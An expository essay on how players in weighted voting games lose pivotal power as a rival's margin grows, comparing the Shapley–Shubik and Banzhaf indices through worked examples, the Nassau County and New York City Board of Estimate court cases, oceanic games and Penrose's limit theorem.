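# Dummy players and the sudden loss of pivotal power as a contest's margin widens

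## Weighted votes, pivotal players and the two power indices

In the theory of voting, a null player, usually called a dummy player, is a participant whose support never changes the result, even if it holds a fair number of votes. A player can become null without losing any votes. For example, two large parties of nearly equal size may each need a small third party in order to govern, but the small party becomes null once one of them wins a majority alone.

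Describing such a loss requires a measure of power other than the number of votes. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, illustrates why with a council of three members who hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. No member has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so the member with 15% is as well placed to form one as the member with 48%. Scholars have proposed many indices that try to measure this kind of power, and most research uses the Shapley–Shubik index or the Banzhaf index.

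### The weighted voting game

A weighted voting game is a contest in which each player has a fixed weight and a group wins if its weights sum to at least a set total, the quota. The usual notation puts the quota first and the weights after it, so Napel's council is [50.1; 48, 37, 15]. A group that reaches the quota is a winning coalition, and it is minimal if losing any one member would drop it below the quota. "Coalition" here means only a set of players, who need not have agreed on anything. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, dislike the word because in ordinary politics it suggests a lasting alliance.

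The list of winning coalitions defines the game, and many different sets of weights can represent the same list. Napel's council is the same game as [2; 1, 1, 1] and [50; 49, 48, 2].

A player is pivotal for a group if its joining turns that group from losing to winning. The other roles follow from this one.

A veto player, such as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, belongs to every winning coalition. Napel writes the Council's rule as [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, …, 1], with ten members of weight 1. If one permanent member stays out, the other fourteen members have a total weight of only 38, one short of the quota. Napel notes that this version leaves out abstention. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, consider the omission serious because a permanent member's abstention has a different effect from both a yes and a no.

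A dictator is a player who can win alone and without whom no coalition can win. In [6; 7, 2, 1], the first player is a dictator and the other two are null players.

A null player is never pivotal, and a game can have one without having a dictator. In [6; 3, 3, 3, 1], the three larger players' votes can total 0, 3, 6 or 9, so the fourth player's single vote never raises a losing total to the quota of 6. Luxembourg, which had one of the seventeen votes in the early Council of the European Economic Community, is the textbook example.

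*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) sets out a meaning of "dummy" slightly wider than "powerless player". Here v(S) = 1 if the coalition S wins and v(S) = 0 if it loses. A null player i satisfies v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S. A dummy player adds to any coalition exactly what it could achieve alone, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) + v({i}) for every S that does not already include i. If i loses alone, v({i}) = 0 and i is a null player. If i wins alone, v({i}) = 1, and the equation can hold only if every coalition without i loses, which makes i a dictator. Strictly, "dummy" therefore covers both the powerless player and the all-powerful one, since neither gains anything by cooperating. Later writers mostly dropped the distinction and used "dummy" only for the powerless player, an ambiguity that the term "null player" avoids.

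In a contest between two main rivals and a third player, the margin is the difference in weight between the rivals, which is 11 points in Napel's council. Leverage is what a player can obtain by offering or withholding its support. Since leverage comes from bargaining and whether a player is pivotal is a matter of arithmetic, the two may not always change together.

### Two ways of counting

Both indices run through every coalition S that leaves player i out, check whether i would be pivotal for it, and add up the cases. With p(S) for the weight that an index gives to coalition S, the common form is

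$$\text{power}_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} p(S)\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when i is pivotal for S and 0 otherwise. The indices differ only in p(S). For n players and a coalition of size s,

$$p(S)=\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\ \text{ (Shapley–Shubik)},\qquad p(S)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\ \text{ (Banzhaf)}.$$

The Shapley–Shubik weight is based on players joining one at a time, with every order equally likely. The members of S can come before i in s! orders, the remaining players can follow in (n−s−1)! orders, and there are n! orders in all. The index is therefore the share of orders in which i is pivotal. In the usual story, which Napel gives, the most enthusiastic supporters of a proposal declare themselves first. The player who completes the majority is the least enthusiastic of those whose votes the proposal needs, and so can ask for the most in return.

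The Banzhaf index treats all groupings of the other players as equally likely, as if each of them tossed a fair coin to vote yes or no. The index for player i is the share of these 2^(n−1) groupings in which i is pivotal.

### The game [6; 5, 3, 2]

Players A, B and C have weights 5, 3 and 2. The winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC. B and C together have only 5 votes, too few to win, so A is a veto player. A also has only 5 votes and cannot win alone, so A is not a dictator. The three players can join a coalition in six orders.

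| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal player |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5, 8, 10 | B |
| A, C, B | 5, 7, 10 | C |
| B, A, C | 3, 8, 10 | A |
| B, C, A | 3, 5, 10 | A |
| C, A, B | 2, 7, 10 | A |
| C, B, A | 2, 5, 10 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their Shapley–Shubik indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The formula gives the same result for A, which is pivotal when it joins {B} or {C}, each with weight 1!·1!/3! = 1/6, and when it joins {B, C}, with weight 2!·0!/3! = 1/3.

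For the Banzhaf index, the players other than A can form four groups: nobody, B, C, and B with C. A is pivotal for all but the empty group, so its index is 3/4. B is pivotal only when A is in and C is out, and C is pivotal only when A is in and B is out. Each of these is one case in four, so B and C both have an index of 1/4. Dividing the three values by their sum, 5/4, gives the normalised Banzhaf index, which is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C.

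B has 50% more votes than C but the same power on either index, because each can help form a majority only by joining A. They would still have equal power if their weights were 4 and 1.

Lionel Penrose, who had the idea first, started by asking how often the result goes a voter's way. This approach gives the same Banzhaf figures and helps to show what they mean. Of the eight ways three players can vote yes or no, A is on the successful side in seven, and B and C in five each. But a null player is also on the successful side half the time, by luck, so Penrose doubled the success rate and subtracted one, as Felsenthal and Machover explain. That gives 3/4 for A, 1/4 each for B and C, 0 for a null player and 1 for a dictator.

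### How far the indices disagree

Dubey and Shapley called the two indices comparable but not equivalent in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, and in weighted games their values are often close. In [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], one of Napel's examples, the largest player has 45% of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index and 44% on the normalised Banzhaf index. The two indices never rank a pair of players in opposite orders in a weighted game. Both give a player zero exactly when it is never pivotal, because both formulas give every coalition a positive weight.

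One way to explain the disagreement is to suppose that every player votes yes with some probability p. If all players share the same p, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a player's chance of being pivotal is its Shapley–Shubik index. If each player has its own p, drawn independently from that range, the chance is its Banzhaf index. In [6; 5, 3, 2], B is pivotal when A votes yes and C votes no. The probability of this is p(1−p) when p is shared, which averages to 1/6, and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 when each player has its own p. The Shapley–Shubik index therefore suits players whose opinions tend to move together, while the Banzhaf index suits players who decide independently.

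Felsenthal and Machover think the two indices measure different things. On their account, the Banzhaf index measures influence over whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley–Shubik index estimates a player's share of a fixed prize that the winners divide, and can only be a relative figure. In a committee of three, each member scores 1/3 on the Shapley–Shubik index under both majority rule and unanimity. The Banzhaf index, before rescaling, gives 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity, because a single member changes the result less often when everyone must agree. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most collective decisions have no spoils to divide, because a bill passes or fails and its consequences fall on everybody. Felsenthal and Machover add that there is no settled theory of bargaining among more than two players, and they doubt that power as a share of a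 prize is a coherent notion. These objections are fair where legislatures pass laws, but they have less force where two rivals bid for a third player's support. Bargaining there is about what the third player gets in return, so the prize notion seems closer to what leverage means.

The normalised Banzhaf index can mislead when the rule or the weights change. Felsenthal and Machover compare [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] with [3; 1, 1, 1, 1]. When the fourth player gains a vote, the first player's chance of being pivotal rises from 1/4 to 3/8, yet its normalised index falls from 1/3 to 1/4 because the players' total power grows faster than its own. The unnormalised figure is therefore better for tracking one player through a changing contest, although a zero on either measure means that the player is never pivotal.

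### Where the indices came from

Dummy players were noticed before the power measures were published. In 1944, in the book that founded game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern noted that it may happen "that no minimal winning coalition contains a certain player i". Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist with mathematical training, published his measure in 1946, but hardly anyone took it up. He had the new United Nations in mind and was considering how many votes each nation should have in a world assembly.

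In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik applied the Shapley value to voting. Shapley had published this formula a year earlier to calculate what a player can expect from a cooperative game. He and Shubik worried that a voting system could hide a bias its designers had neither intended nor noticed. They also claimed that any other scheme for dividing up power would lead to logical inconsistency. Felsenthal and Machover reject this claim because the proof that Shapley and Shubik cited covers cooperative games in general and does not carry over to voting games alone.

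John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, independently reinvented Penrose's approach in 1965. The US Supreme Court had just ruled that citizens' votes should count equally as far as possible, and some local governments hoped to comply by giving their representatives unequal numbers of votes. Banzhaf set out to show that this did not work, and his best-known example was the county board of Nassau County, New York. He counted the voting combinations in which each member could change the result, and he cared only about the ratios between members' counts. His followers later rescaled the counts to sum to 1.

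### What "a priori" leaves out

Both indices measure a priori power, the power a player has from the rule and the weights alone. They exclude preferences, alliances, diplomatic skill and the issue at stake. Banzhaf's *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968) separates the inequalities built into a voting system from those that result from how people choose to vote. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state may have no practical hope of affecting an election, but the measure excludes this disadvantage because it results from how other people vote. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal a priori power to equality before the law, which does not guarantee equal results.

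Critics such as the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis have called these indices useless because real players have known opinions and do not vote at random. Felsenthal and Machover accept that a priori power does not measure actual power when the voters and the issues are known. They defend it as a tool for designing fair rules, as a baseline for judging the effect of real alliances, and as the best available guess about a distant future in which nobody knows who will side with whom.

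That concession matters a great deal for a small player between two rivals. In Napel's council each member scores 1/3 on the Shapley–Shubik index, which counts the coalition of the 48% and 37% members equally with the others. If those two would never combine, the 15% member belongs to every winning coalition that can form, and 1/3 understates its position. If instead the 15% member would never join either of them, it has no bargaining power, but its index is still 1/3.

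## The case that power falls in steps when one side can win alone

In Napel's council, the member with 15% of the votes scores 1/3 when the other two hold 48% and 37%, and it would score the same if they held 49% and 36%. If the largest member then took two more points from its rival, making the split 51% to 34%, the third member would score zero while still holding 15%. On the view that power falls in steps, a small player between two rivals always loses its power this way. One rival's lead can grow for some time without affecting the small player, until a shift of a vote or two leaves it with no power.

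### Two rivals and a third player

The rivals A and B have weights a and b, with a ≥ b, and a third player C has weight c, with 0 < c ≤ b. Under a simple majority, a group wins if it holds more than half the votes, which means it outweighs the remaining players combined.

Three players can form seven groups, and in five of them the margin between A and B makes no difference to the result. A and B together outweigh C, A and C together outweigh B, and all three together win. B alone loses, and so does C alone. That leaves A alone and the pair B and C. A wins alone when

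$$a > b + c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a-b > c.$$

B and C win together when a − b is less than c. If a − b equals c, A has half the votes and B and C together have the other half, so neither side wins. The distribution of power therefore depends only on whether the margin is smaller than, equal to or larger than C's weight.

Suppose there are 100 votes, the quota is 51 and C has 4 votes. The table lists the indices in the order A, B, C, and the Banzhaf figures are unnormalised.

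| Votes of A, B, C | Margin | Winning coalitions | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 48, 4 | 0 | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 49, 47, 4 | 2 | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 50, 46, 4 | 4 | AB, AC, ABC | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 51, 45, 4 | 6 | A, AB, AC, ABC | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

At 48–48 and 49–47, any two players can win together, so C is pivotal whenever it joins second. C joins second in two of the six orders, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3. C is pivotal for two of the four possible groups without it, {A} and {B}, so its Banzhaf index is 1/2.

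At 50–46, B and C together have only 50 votes. A still cannot win alone, but nobody can win without it, so A has a veto. The winning coalitions, and therefore the scores, are the same as in [6; 5, 3, 2]. At 51–45, A reaches the quota alone, so C is never pivotal.

The halfway stage at 50–46 exists only because 100 votes can split evenly. If C had a fifth vote, the total would be 101 and the quota would still be 51. At 50–46, B and C would then have 51 votes together, and C would keep its full 1/3 of the power. If one vote moved from B to A, making the split 51–45, A could win alone and C would have no power.

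At 51–45, B becomes a null player at the same moment as C, despite having more than eleven times as many votes. B and C have identical scores in every row of the table, so B's 41 extra votes never give it more power than C. The indices measure a player's ability to change the result by switching sides, and once A has 51 votes, the players holding the other 49 cannot change it. B's loss of power is perhaps the strangest consequence of the step view, since most people would call a 51–45 contest close and would not think of the loser as powerless.

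A heavier third player has no more power than a lighter one while its rivals are close, but it keeps that power at larger margins. If C had 20 of the 100 votes, it would keep its 1/3 up to a 49–31 lead for A, a margin of 18, and would lose everything at 51–29.

Both indices produce these steps because both depend only on which coalitions win. That changes only when some group's total crosses the quota, so any other shift in votes leaves every player's score the same. Here, both indices halve C's power at 50–46 and reduce it to zero at 51–45. Switching from one index to the other therefore doesn't resolve an objection to the steps.

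The steps also make sense in terms of bargaining. At 49–47, C can give either rival a majority, so both have a reason to seek its support. At 50–46, C can no longer make B win, although the two can still deny A a majority. A needs one partner and can choose either B or C, so they compete for that role. At 51–45, A does not need C's votes and B cannot win with them, so both lose their reason to bargain with C at the same time. If A and B would never cooperate, the fall is steeper, because every possible majority needs C up to a margin of 4 and none needs it beyond that.

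Banzhaf made a similar point in 1965, when he wrote that a legislator's power meets its test "only when the other representatives are closely divided" (quoted in de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, 2026). For three players, the derivation defines "closely divided" exactly, as a gap between the other two that is no larger than the legislator's own weight. It assumes that everyone knows the margin and that a single player holds the small votes, and the steps become less sharp when either assumption fails.

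### The Nassau County Board of Supervisors

Banzhaf's own example shows that a player can be null with far more than 4% of the votes. Nassau County, just east of New York City, had a board of six supervisors who had cast weighted votes since 1917. Hempstead, the largest town, had two of the supervisors. The lecture slides *The Mathematics of Power* give the board's votes in 1964:

| Supervisor | Votes |
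|---|---|
| Hempstead, first supervisor | 31 |
| Hempstead, second supervisor | 31 |
| Oyster Bay | 28 |
| North Hempstead | 21 |
| Long Beach | 2 |
| Glen Cove | 2 |

The total was 115 and a majority was 58, so the game is [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]. Any two of the three largest members could win, since even 31 and 28 make 59. None of the three could win with only the smaller members' help, because 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 is 56. The outcome therefore depended only on whether at least two of the three largest members agreed, and the smaller members' votes could never change it. North Hempstead had 18% of the votes but, like Glen Cove, had no power.

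Suppose the other five members had kept their votes and the majority threshold had changed with the total. North Hempstead would have been a null player with any number of votes from 0 to 23. With 24, the total would have been 118 and the majority 60. One Hempstead supervisor and Oyster Bay, with 59 votes between them, would then have needed one more vote. North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove could each have supplied it, so all three would have become pivotal at once, even though Long Beach and Glen Cove had gained no votes.

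This game differs from the contest at 51–45 because no member could win alone. But Hempstead's two supervisors represented the same town. If they always voted together, they formed one player with 62 votes, more than the quota, and Oyster Bay's 28 votes were as useless as the other members' votes.

The 1964 figures are a standard teaching example and the arithmetic is sound, but they fit poorly with the court records and may not describe how the board really voted. The charter in force since 1939 barred any one town's supervisors from casting more than half the votes, and New York's highest court put Hempstead's share at 49.6% in 1970. The textbook figures give Hempstead 62 of 115 votes, or 54%. If the cap applied, the two Hempstead supervisors needed a third member's votes to win, and even Glen Cove's could have been enough.

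### Measured power becomes a legal standard

The Supreme Court's rule of one person, one vote forced New York's counties to change boards that gave each town the same vote regardless of its size. In Washington County, Kingsbury had 11,012 residents and Dresden 426. The county proposed giving each town's representatives one vote for every 279 residents, and neighbouring Saratoga County had a similar plan.

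The New York Court of Appeals, in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), refused to accept either plan without proof that it worked. Chief Judge Fuld's opinion adopted almost all of Banzhaf's reasoning. Under that reasoning, a legislator's power is his ability to affect the passage of a measure by his vote, and the number of votes he holds is a poor guide to it. Fuld gave two examples of an invalid plan. In one, a legislator who represents 60% of the people and casts 60% of the votes has 100% of the power under simple majority rule. In the other, a legislator who represents 5% of the people can never cast a decisive vote. The first legislator is a dictator and the second is a null player, and the court held that the constitution ruled out both. Ideally, each member's share of decisive votes would match the share of the population he represented.

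Fuld deliberately left personal influence out of this standard. Some legislators will always sway others through expertise, wealth or reputation, and the court found nothing unconstitutional in that. It also held that experience with a plan in use would not be relevant evidence, because the only test was each member's theoretical power. Nobody could see that power by looking at the votes, so a county that wanted weighted voting had to produce a computer analysis.

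Judge Breitel, dissenting, thought that challengers should have to prove a plan defective, and he preferred to leave counties room to experiment. But he agreed with the majority that a large enough share of the votes could amount to complete control, and he too would have struck down a plan that let one populous town enact or veto legislation through a single representative.

### A majority that is not a majority

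The Iannucci standard worsened a problem in Nassau County, where Hempstead had more than half of the population. In 1970 the state's highest court struck down the cap on Hempstead's votes because the cap kept a majority of the people from ever having a majority on the board. But if Hempstead had a majority of the votes and its supervisors voted together, it would have all the power, which the same court had condemned in 1967. A town that votes as one cannot have a majority of the votes and only 56% of the power, because its power jumps to 100% as soon as it can win alone.

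The county tried to keep Hempstead from winning alone by raising the quota. Its 1972 law measured a supervisor's power "by the mathematical possibility of his casting a decisive vote", and the version of the charter that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York quoted in *Jackson v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1993) required every town's power to be "greater than zero". The law gave Hempstead 70 of the 130 votes. An ordinary majority would have been 66, but the law required 71, so Hempstead was one vote short.

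The votes and population shares below come from *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors*, a 1984 decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The power figures are normalised Banzhaf indices. In the last column, Hempstead's two supervisors count as a single player.

| Municipality | Votes | Population | Power if 66 votes win | Power if 71 votes win | Power if 71 votes win and Hempstead votes as one |
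|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead | 35 + 35 | 56.2% | 66.7% | 55.6% | 78.9% |
| Oyster Bay | 32 | 23.1% | 33.3% | 20.4% | 5.3% |
| North Hempstead | 23 | 16.5% | 0% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Long Beach | 3 | 2.3% | 0% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 1.8% | 0% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

The county's table gave Hempstead 54.6% at the quota of 71, but the table's five figures for that quota sum to only 99.2%. By a direct count, Hempstead has 30 of the 54 pivotal cases, or 55.6%.

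With an ordinary majority of 66, the new votes would have recreated the 1964 game, in which any two of the three largest members can win and the other three are dummies. The small municipalities had power only because the quota was five votes higher. The higher quota also brought the members' measured power close to their population shares, although Glen Cove now had about three times as much power as its population warranted.

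The last column shows how much this depended on Hempstead's supervisors acting independently. Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding up the Banzhaf figures of members who vote as a bloc, because the calculation assumes that everyone decides separately. The plaintiffs in the 1993 case said that the two Hempstead supervisors voted together most of the time, if not always, and cited Banzhaf's point that the town's power was not simply the sum of its supervisors' power. When the two cast their 70 votes together, Hempstead was in A's position at 50–46. It had a veto and could win with any one partner, so Oyster Bay, with 32 votes, had no more power than Glen Cove, with 2. One more vote for Hempstead would have made the other four municipalities null.

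The county executive, Ralph Caso, wrote in his veto message that saying "that a majority is not a majority" debased voters' rights. The trial judge, Mario Pittoni, quoted him with approval and struck the law down in 1972 in *Franklin v. Krause*, calling it a strained attempt to keep the old system. The state's highest court reversed his decision the next year. It accepted the gap between power and population, a range of 7.3 percentage points, and noted that the plan came close to equality "without granting Hempstead 100% voting power". The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in 1974, and ten years later the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit relied on that dismissal to uphold the board's revised votes.

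Those revised votes, adopted in 1982, were 30, 28, 22, 15, 7 and 6, with 65 needed to pass a measure. The plaintiffs' expert in the 1993 case pointed out that under that rule Long Beach had only one more vote than Glen Cove but three times its power, because it was pivotal for three groups and Glen Cove for one. On matters that needed 72 votes, Oyster Bay with 22 votes had no more power than North Hempstead with 15, because each was pivotal for nine groups. Any weighted board with so few members will have similar irregularities, though the expert considered them defects in the plan.

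### The Supreme Court's refusal

The US Supreme Court examined the index more fully in a case about New York City. The city's Board of Estimate, which controlled contracts and land use and shared control of the budget, had eight members. The mayor, the comptroller and the president of the city council had two votes each, and the presidents of the five boroughs had one each. Brooklyn had 2.2 million people and Staten Island about 350,000, yet their presidents had equal votes.

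The city defended this arrangement with Banzhaf's method. Each citywide member was pivotal in 104 cases and each borough president in 48, out of 552 across all members. The city then divided each official's share by the square root of the population that elected him, because one citizen's chance of deciding an election falls roughly with the square root of the number of voters. By this measure the greatest inequality between boroughs was 30.8%, compared with 78% when measured simply by population per representative, even with the citywide members included.

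In *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Banzhaf's method and found the board unconstitutional. It repeated its 1971 view that the approach "remains a theoretical one" and ignores party, race, past voting and other influences on how people vote. It also agreed with the lower court that the calculation did not reflect how the board worked in practice. Determining whether districts had equal power over decisions would be a "difficult and ever-changing task", and the Court thought a formula that ignored the board's daily operations was poorly suited to it. The justices preferred the simpler requirement that representatives come from districts of equal population. Justice Blackmun added that even a 30.8% inequality would be too large.

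In 1967 the New York court excluded evidence of how a board behaved because it held that only theoretical power mattered. The Supreme Court took the opposite view, objecting to the index because it measured only theoretical power.

In defending the index against critics in general, Felsenthal and Machover do not mention this ruling, but they answer the objection directly. The European Union gave its four largest members ten votes each in 1995. This equalised the part of their power that came from the rule, though nobody supposed that it made the four equally influential. Felsenthal and Machover argue that measuring that part requires going behind a "veil of ignorance" and disregarding everything else. On this account, the Court faulted the index for omitting things that it is designed to leave out.

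The reply seems right about the design of rules, but it does not justify the city's figure of 30.8%. That figure depends on treating every combination of votes as equally likely, and the Court had good reason to doubt that New York's politicians and voters behaved that way. The scores of 1/3 and 1/6 in the three-player contest depend on similar assumptions.

A score of zero does not depend on how members tend to vote. North Hempstead's 21 votes could not change the result under any combination of the other members' votes, so no facts about party, race or habit could have made them decisive. The Court's objection therefore weakens the indices as measures of how much power a player has, but not their finding that a player has none. This helps the step view considerably, because its central claim is that power drops to zero, and how much power a player had before the drop matters less.

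How members vote can still show that the analyst has the wrong list of players. The Board of Estimate's three citywide members had six of the eleven votes, so if they had always voted together, the borough presidents would have been dummy players. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that the citywide members often disagreed, and that the borough presidents then settled the matter. Hempstead's two supervisors, by contrast, apparently acted as a single player.

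### After the ruling

Nassau County argued that the Supreme Court had rejected the index only as a way of measuring inequality between voters, and that a county could still use it to set its supervisors' votes. The county said that how a legislator actually voted had no bearing on how many votes he should have. In 1993, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York found the distinction between the two uses artificial and held the board's structure unconstitutional. According to Nassau County's official history, a 19-district legislature replaced the board and first met on January 1, 1996.

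Other New York counties kept weighted voting. De Raaij and colleagues report that every county that uses towns as its districts still sets votes by measured power, as the 1967 decision requires. The state's association of counties (NYSAC) gives the same reason for this as the court did. Its *Redistricting and Weighted Voting Systems* uses the example of a town in Columbia County with more than half the population, which "alone could run the county" if votes were proportional to population.

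Setting votes in this way takes trial and error, because small changes in votes often leave power unchanged but occasionally change it a lot. Bezila, Mukherjee and Bishop tried about a thousand combinations of votes for Ontario County, near Rochester, before choosing one set for simple majorities and another for two-thirds majorities (*Ontario County Weighted Voting*, 2022).

De Raaij and colleagues report another result from the same county, which had commissioned one of them to calculate votes for its 21-member board. For decisions that need three-quarters of the votes, the best fit gave the town of Victor 26.5% of the weight, although it had only 14.1% of the population. Any member with more than a quarter of the weight can block such a decision, so Victor gained a veto, yet its measured power stayed close to its population share. Gaining a veto doubled A's Shapley–Shubik index from 1/3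 to 2/3 in the three-player contest, whereas Victor's Banzhaf index barely changed. The jumps in the three-player table are therefore large partly because there are only three players, and a player in a larger body can cross an important threshold without a comparable change in its score.

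## The case that power declines gradually

The sudden loss of power in the three-player contest can become gradual in two ways. If many players hold the small votes instead of one, their combined power can shrink a little with each vote the leader gains. If nobody knows the margin yet, a small player has some chance of being pivotal at any expected lead, and this chance falls smoothly as the expected lead grows. Both arguments need assumptions that may not hold.

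### One large player and many small ones

Suppose that one player has k votes and n other players have one vote each. In a random order of joining, the large player is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions, so the number r of small players ahead of it is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n. The large player is pivotal when r votes fall short of the quota q but r + k votes reach it, which means

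$$q-k \;\le\; r \;\le\; q-1 .$$

This range contains exactly k whole numbers. Under simple majority they all lie between 0 and n as long as k is at most n + 1. The large player is therefore pivotal in k of n + 1 equally likely cases, and its Shapley–Shubik index is

$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

The small players share the rest equally. With 100 of them, the figures are as follows.

| Votes of the large player | Votes needed to win | Small players' share of the votes | Large player's power | Small players' combined power |
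|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61 | 83.3% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 50 | 76 | 66.7% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 90 | 96 | 52.6% | 89.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 101 | 50.0% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 101 | 101 | 49.8% | 100% | 0% |

The small players together lose 1/101 of the total power with each vote the large player gains, including the vote that makes it a dictator. In the three-player contest, by contrast, the other two players together lost a third of the total power when A gained the vote that gave it a majority.

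The small players lose most of their power while they still have most of the votes. At k = 90 they hold 53% of the votes but 11% of the power, even though they would win every time if they all voted together. Their power therefore declines as much because they don't act together as because the large player grows.

If k and n are very large, the 1 in n + 1 is negligible and the index approaches k/n. If the large player holds a share w of all the votes, this equals w/(1−w), so a player with a third of the votes has half the power, and one with half the votes has all of it. The mathematicians John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley studied contests of this kind in 1961 and called them oceanic games. The abstract of *Values of Large Games II* (1978), their published account, explains that the word "ocean" suggests "the total lack of order or cohesion that is assumed" among the small players.

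### Two rivals and an ocean

The same approach works for two large rivals, A and B, with an ocean of tiny voters between them. Let x be the margin divided by the ocean's total weight, so x is 0 when the rivals are level and 1 when A is about to win alone. Neyman (1988), in *Weighted Majority Games Have Asymptotic Value*, produces a random order by giving every player an arrival time drawn at random between 0 and 1. If A arrives at time t, a fraction t of the ocean has already arrived, and B has arrived with probability t.

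If B has not arrived, A completes a majority as long as more than (1−x)/2 of the ocean has. If B has arrived, A completes a majority only if less than (1+x)/2 of the ocean has, because otherwise B and the ocean have already won. A's Shapley–Shubik index is therefore

$$\int_{(1-x)/2}^{1}(1-t)\,dt+\int_{0}^{(1+x)/2}t\,dt=\frac{(1+x)^2}{4}.$$

The same calculation gives B a power of (1−x)²/4, which leaves (1−x²)/2 for the ocean. The table compares an ocean with 4% of the votes to a single player with the same 4%.

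| Margin (percentage points) | A's power | B's power | Ocean's combined power | Power of a single player with 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 39.1% | 14.1% | 46.9% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 56.3% | 6.3% | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 76.6% | 1.6% | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |

When the small votes are divided among many people, the ocean's power falls slowly at first and then quickly, but it runs out at almost the same margin as the single player's. Dividing the votes also removes the oddest feature of the step view, that B had no more power than C at any margin. At a margin of 2, B now has only a sixth of the ocean's power, despite holding 47% of the votes.

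The small voters would gain from forming a bloc when the margin is wider than the point where x² = 1/3, about 2.3 points in this example, and lose from it when the margin is narrower. As the margin widens past that point, a bloc keeps its full third of the power until A no longer needs it, while the unorganised voters' share keeps shrinking.

### On the Banzhaf index the drop comes earlier

These slopes depend on the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf index treats each small player's vote as a separate coin toss, so the number of yes votes among 100 single voters is usually close to 50, with a standard deviation of five. A player with 20 votes facing those 100 voters is therefore pivotal about 95% of the time. Each single voter is pivotal about 1.1% of the time, compared with 8% in a body of 101 equal voters. If the large player has 50 votes, a third of the total, a single voter's chance falls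 to about one in five million.

As the number of small players in the ocean grows without limit, the Banzhaf power of one large player tends to 100% under simple majority, however small its fixed share of the votes. This is a special case of a theorem that de Raaij and colleagues prove for a family of indices. With two large rivals, the one that is ahead gets all the power, even if its lead is tiny, because the ocean splits almost exactly in half and its votes cancel out. The ocean therefore produces a steeper drop than the single player did, and the drop comes as soon as the rivals are no longer tied.

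The two indices therefore disagree completely about the effect of a crowd of small voters, and at least one body of evidence favours Banzhaf. In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Leech (2001) calculated both indices for the shareholders of 444 large British companies, most of which had a few large holders and thousands of small ones. At Securicor, the largest holder had 31.6% of the votes. Its Shapley–Shubik index was about 45%, close to the 46% that w/(1−w) gives, while its Banzhaf index was over 93%.

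Leech then asked which figure matched what people in business believed about control. The London Stock Exchange's listing rules defined a controlling shareholding as 30% of the votes, and a 1932 study of American corporations had put the usual threshold at about 20%. By these standards, the Shapley–Shubik index greatly understated the power of large shareholders, so Leech rejected it for this use.

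The finding counts against a gradual decline in power, but it has another possible explanation. Leech mentions that company meetings are often poorly attended. If shareholders with less than 63% of Securicor's votes took part, the largest holder had a majority of the votes cast and could win alone, even if the others did not vote as if by coin toss. Leech also limits the comparison to decisions that affect all shareholders alike, and says it does not apply to a fight over how to divide the profits. Bargaining over a small player's support is closer to a fight over profits.

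### Penrose's limit theorem

A better-known result, Penrose's limit theorem, seems to imply that null players arise mainly in small committees. Lionel Penrose claimed in 1946, without proving it, that in a large voting body the ratio of two members' power is close to the ratio of their votes. Napel explains that a member's votes are counted all together or not at all, and that this matters less when there are more members. Ines Lindner and Moshé Machover proved special cases of the theorem in 2004.

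The theorem covers an endless sequence of players whose weights are whole numbers below some fixed limit. As players join, the ratio of any two players' power approaches the ratio of their weights, under conditions that depend on the power index. For the Banzhaf index, Lindner and Machover's proof requires a quota of one half and requires the weights that keep recurring to have no common divisor greater than 1. For the Shapley–Shubik index, any quota short of unanimity works, but the proof also requires each type of player to keep a real share of the total weight.

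In Napel's example of a failure, one player has 1 vote and all the others have 2. With four players the game is [4; 1, 2, 2, 2], and the first player is null because any two of the others win without it, while one of them still loses with its help. With five players the game is [5; 1, 2, 2, 2, 2], and the first player has as much power as anyone else. As more players join, the first player alternates between no power and an equal share, so even a huge body can have a null player.

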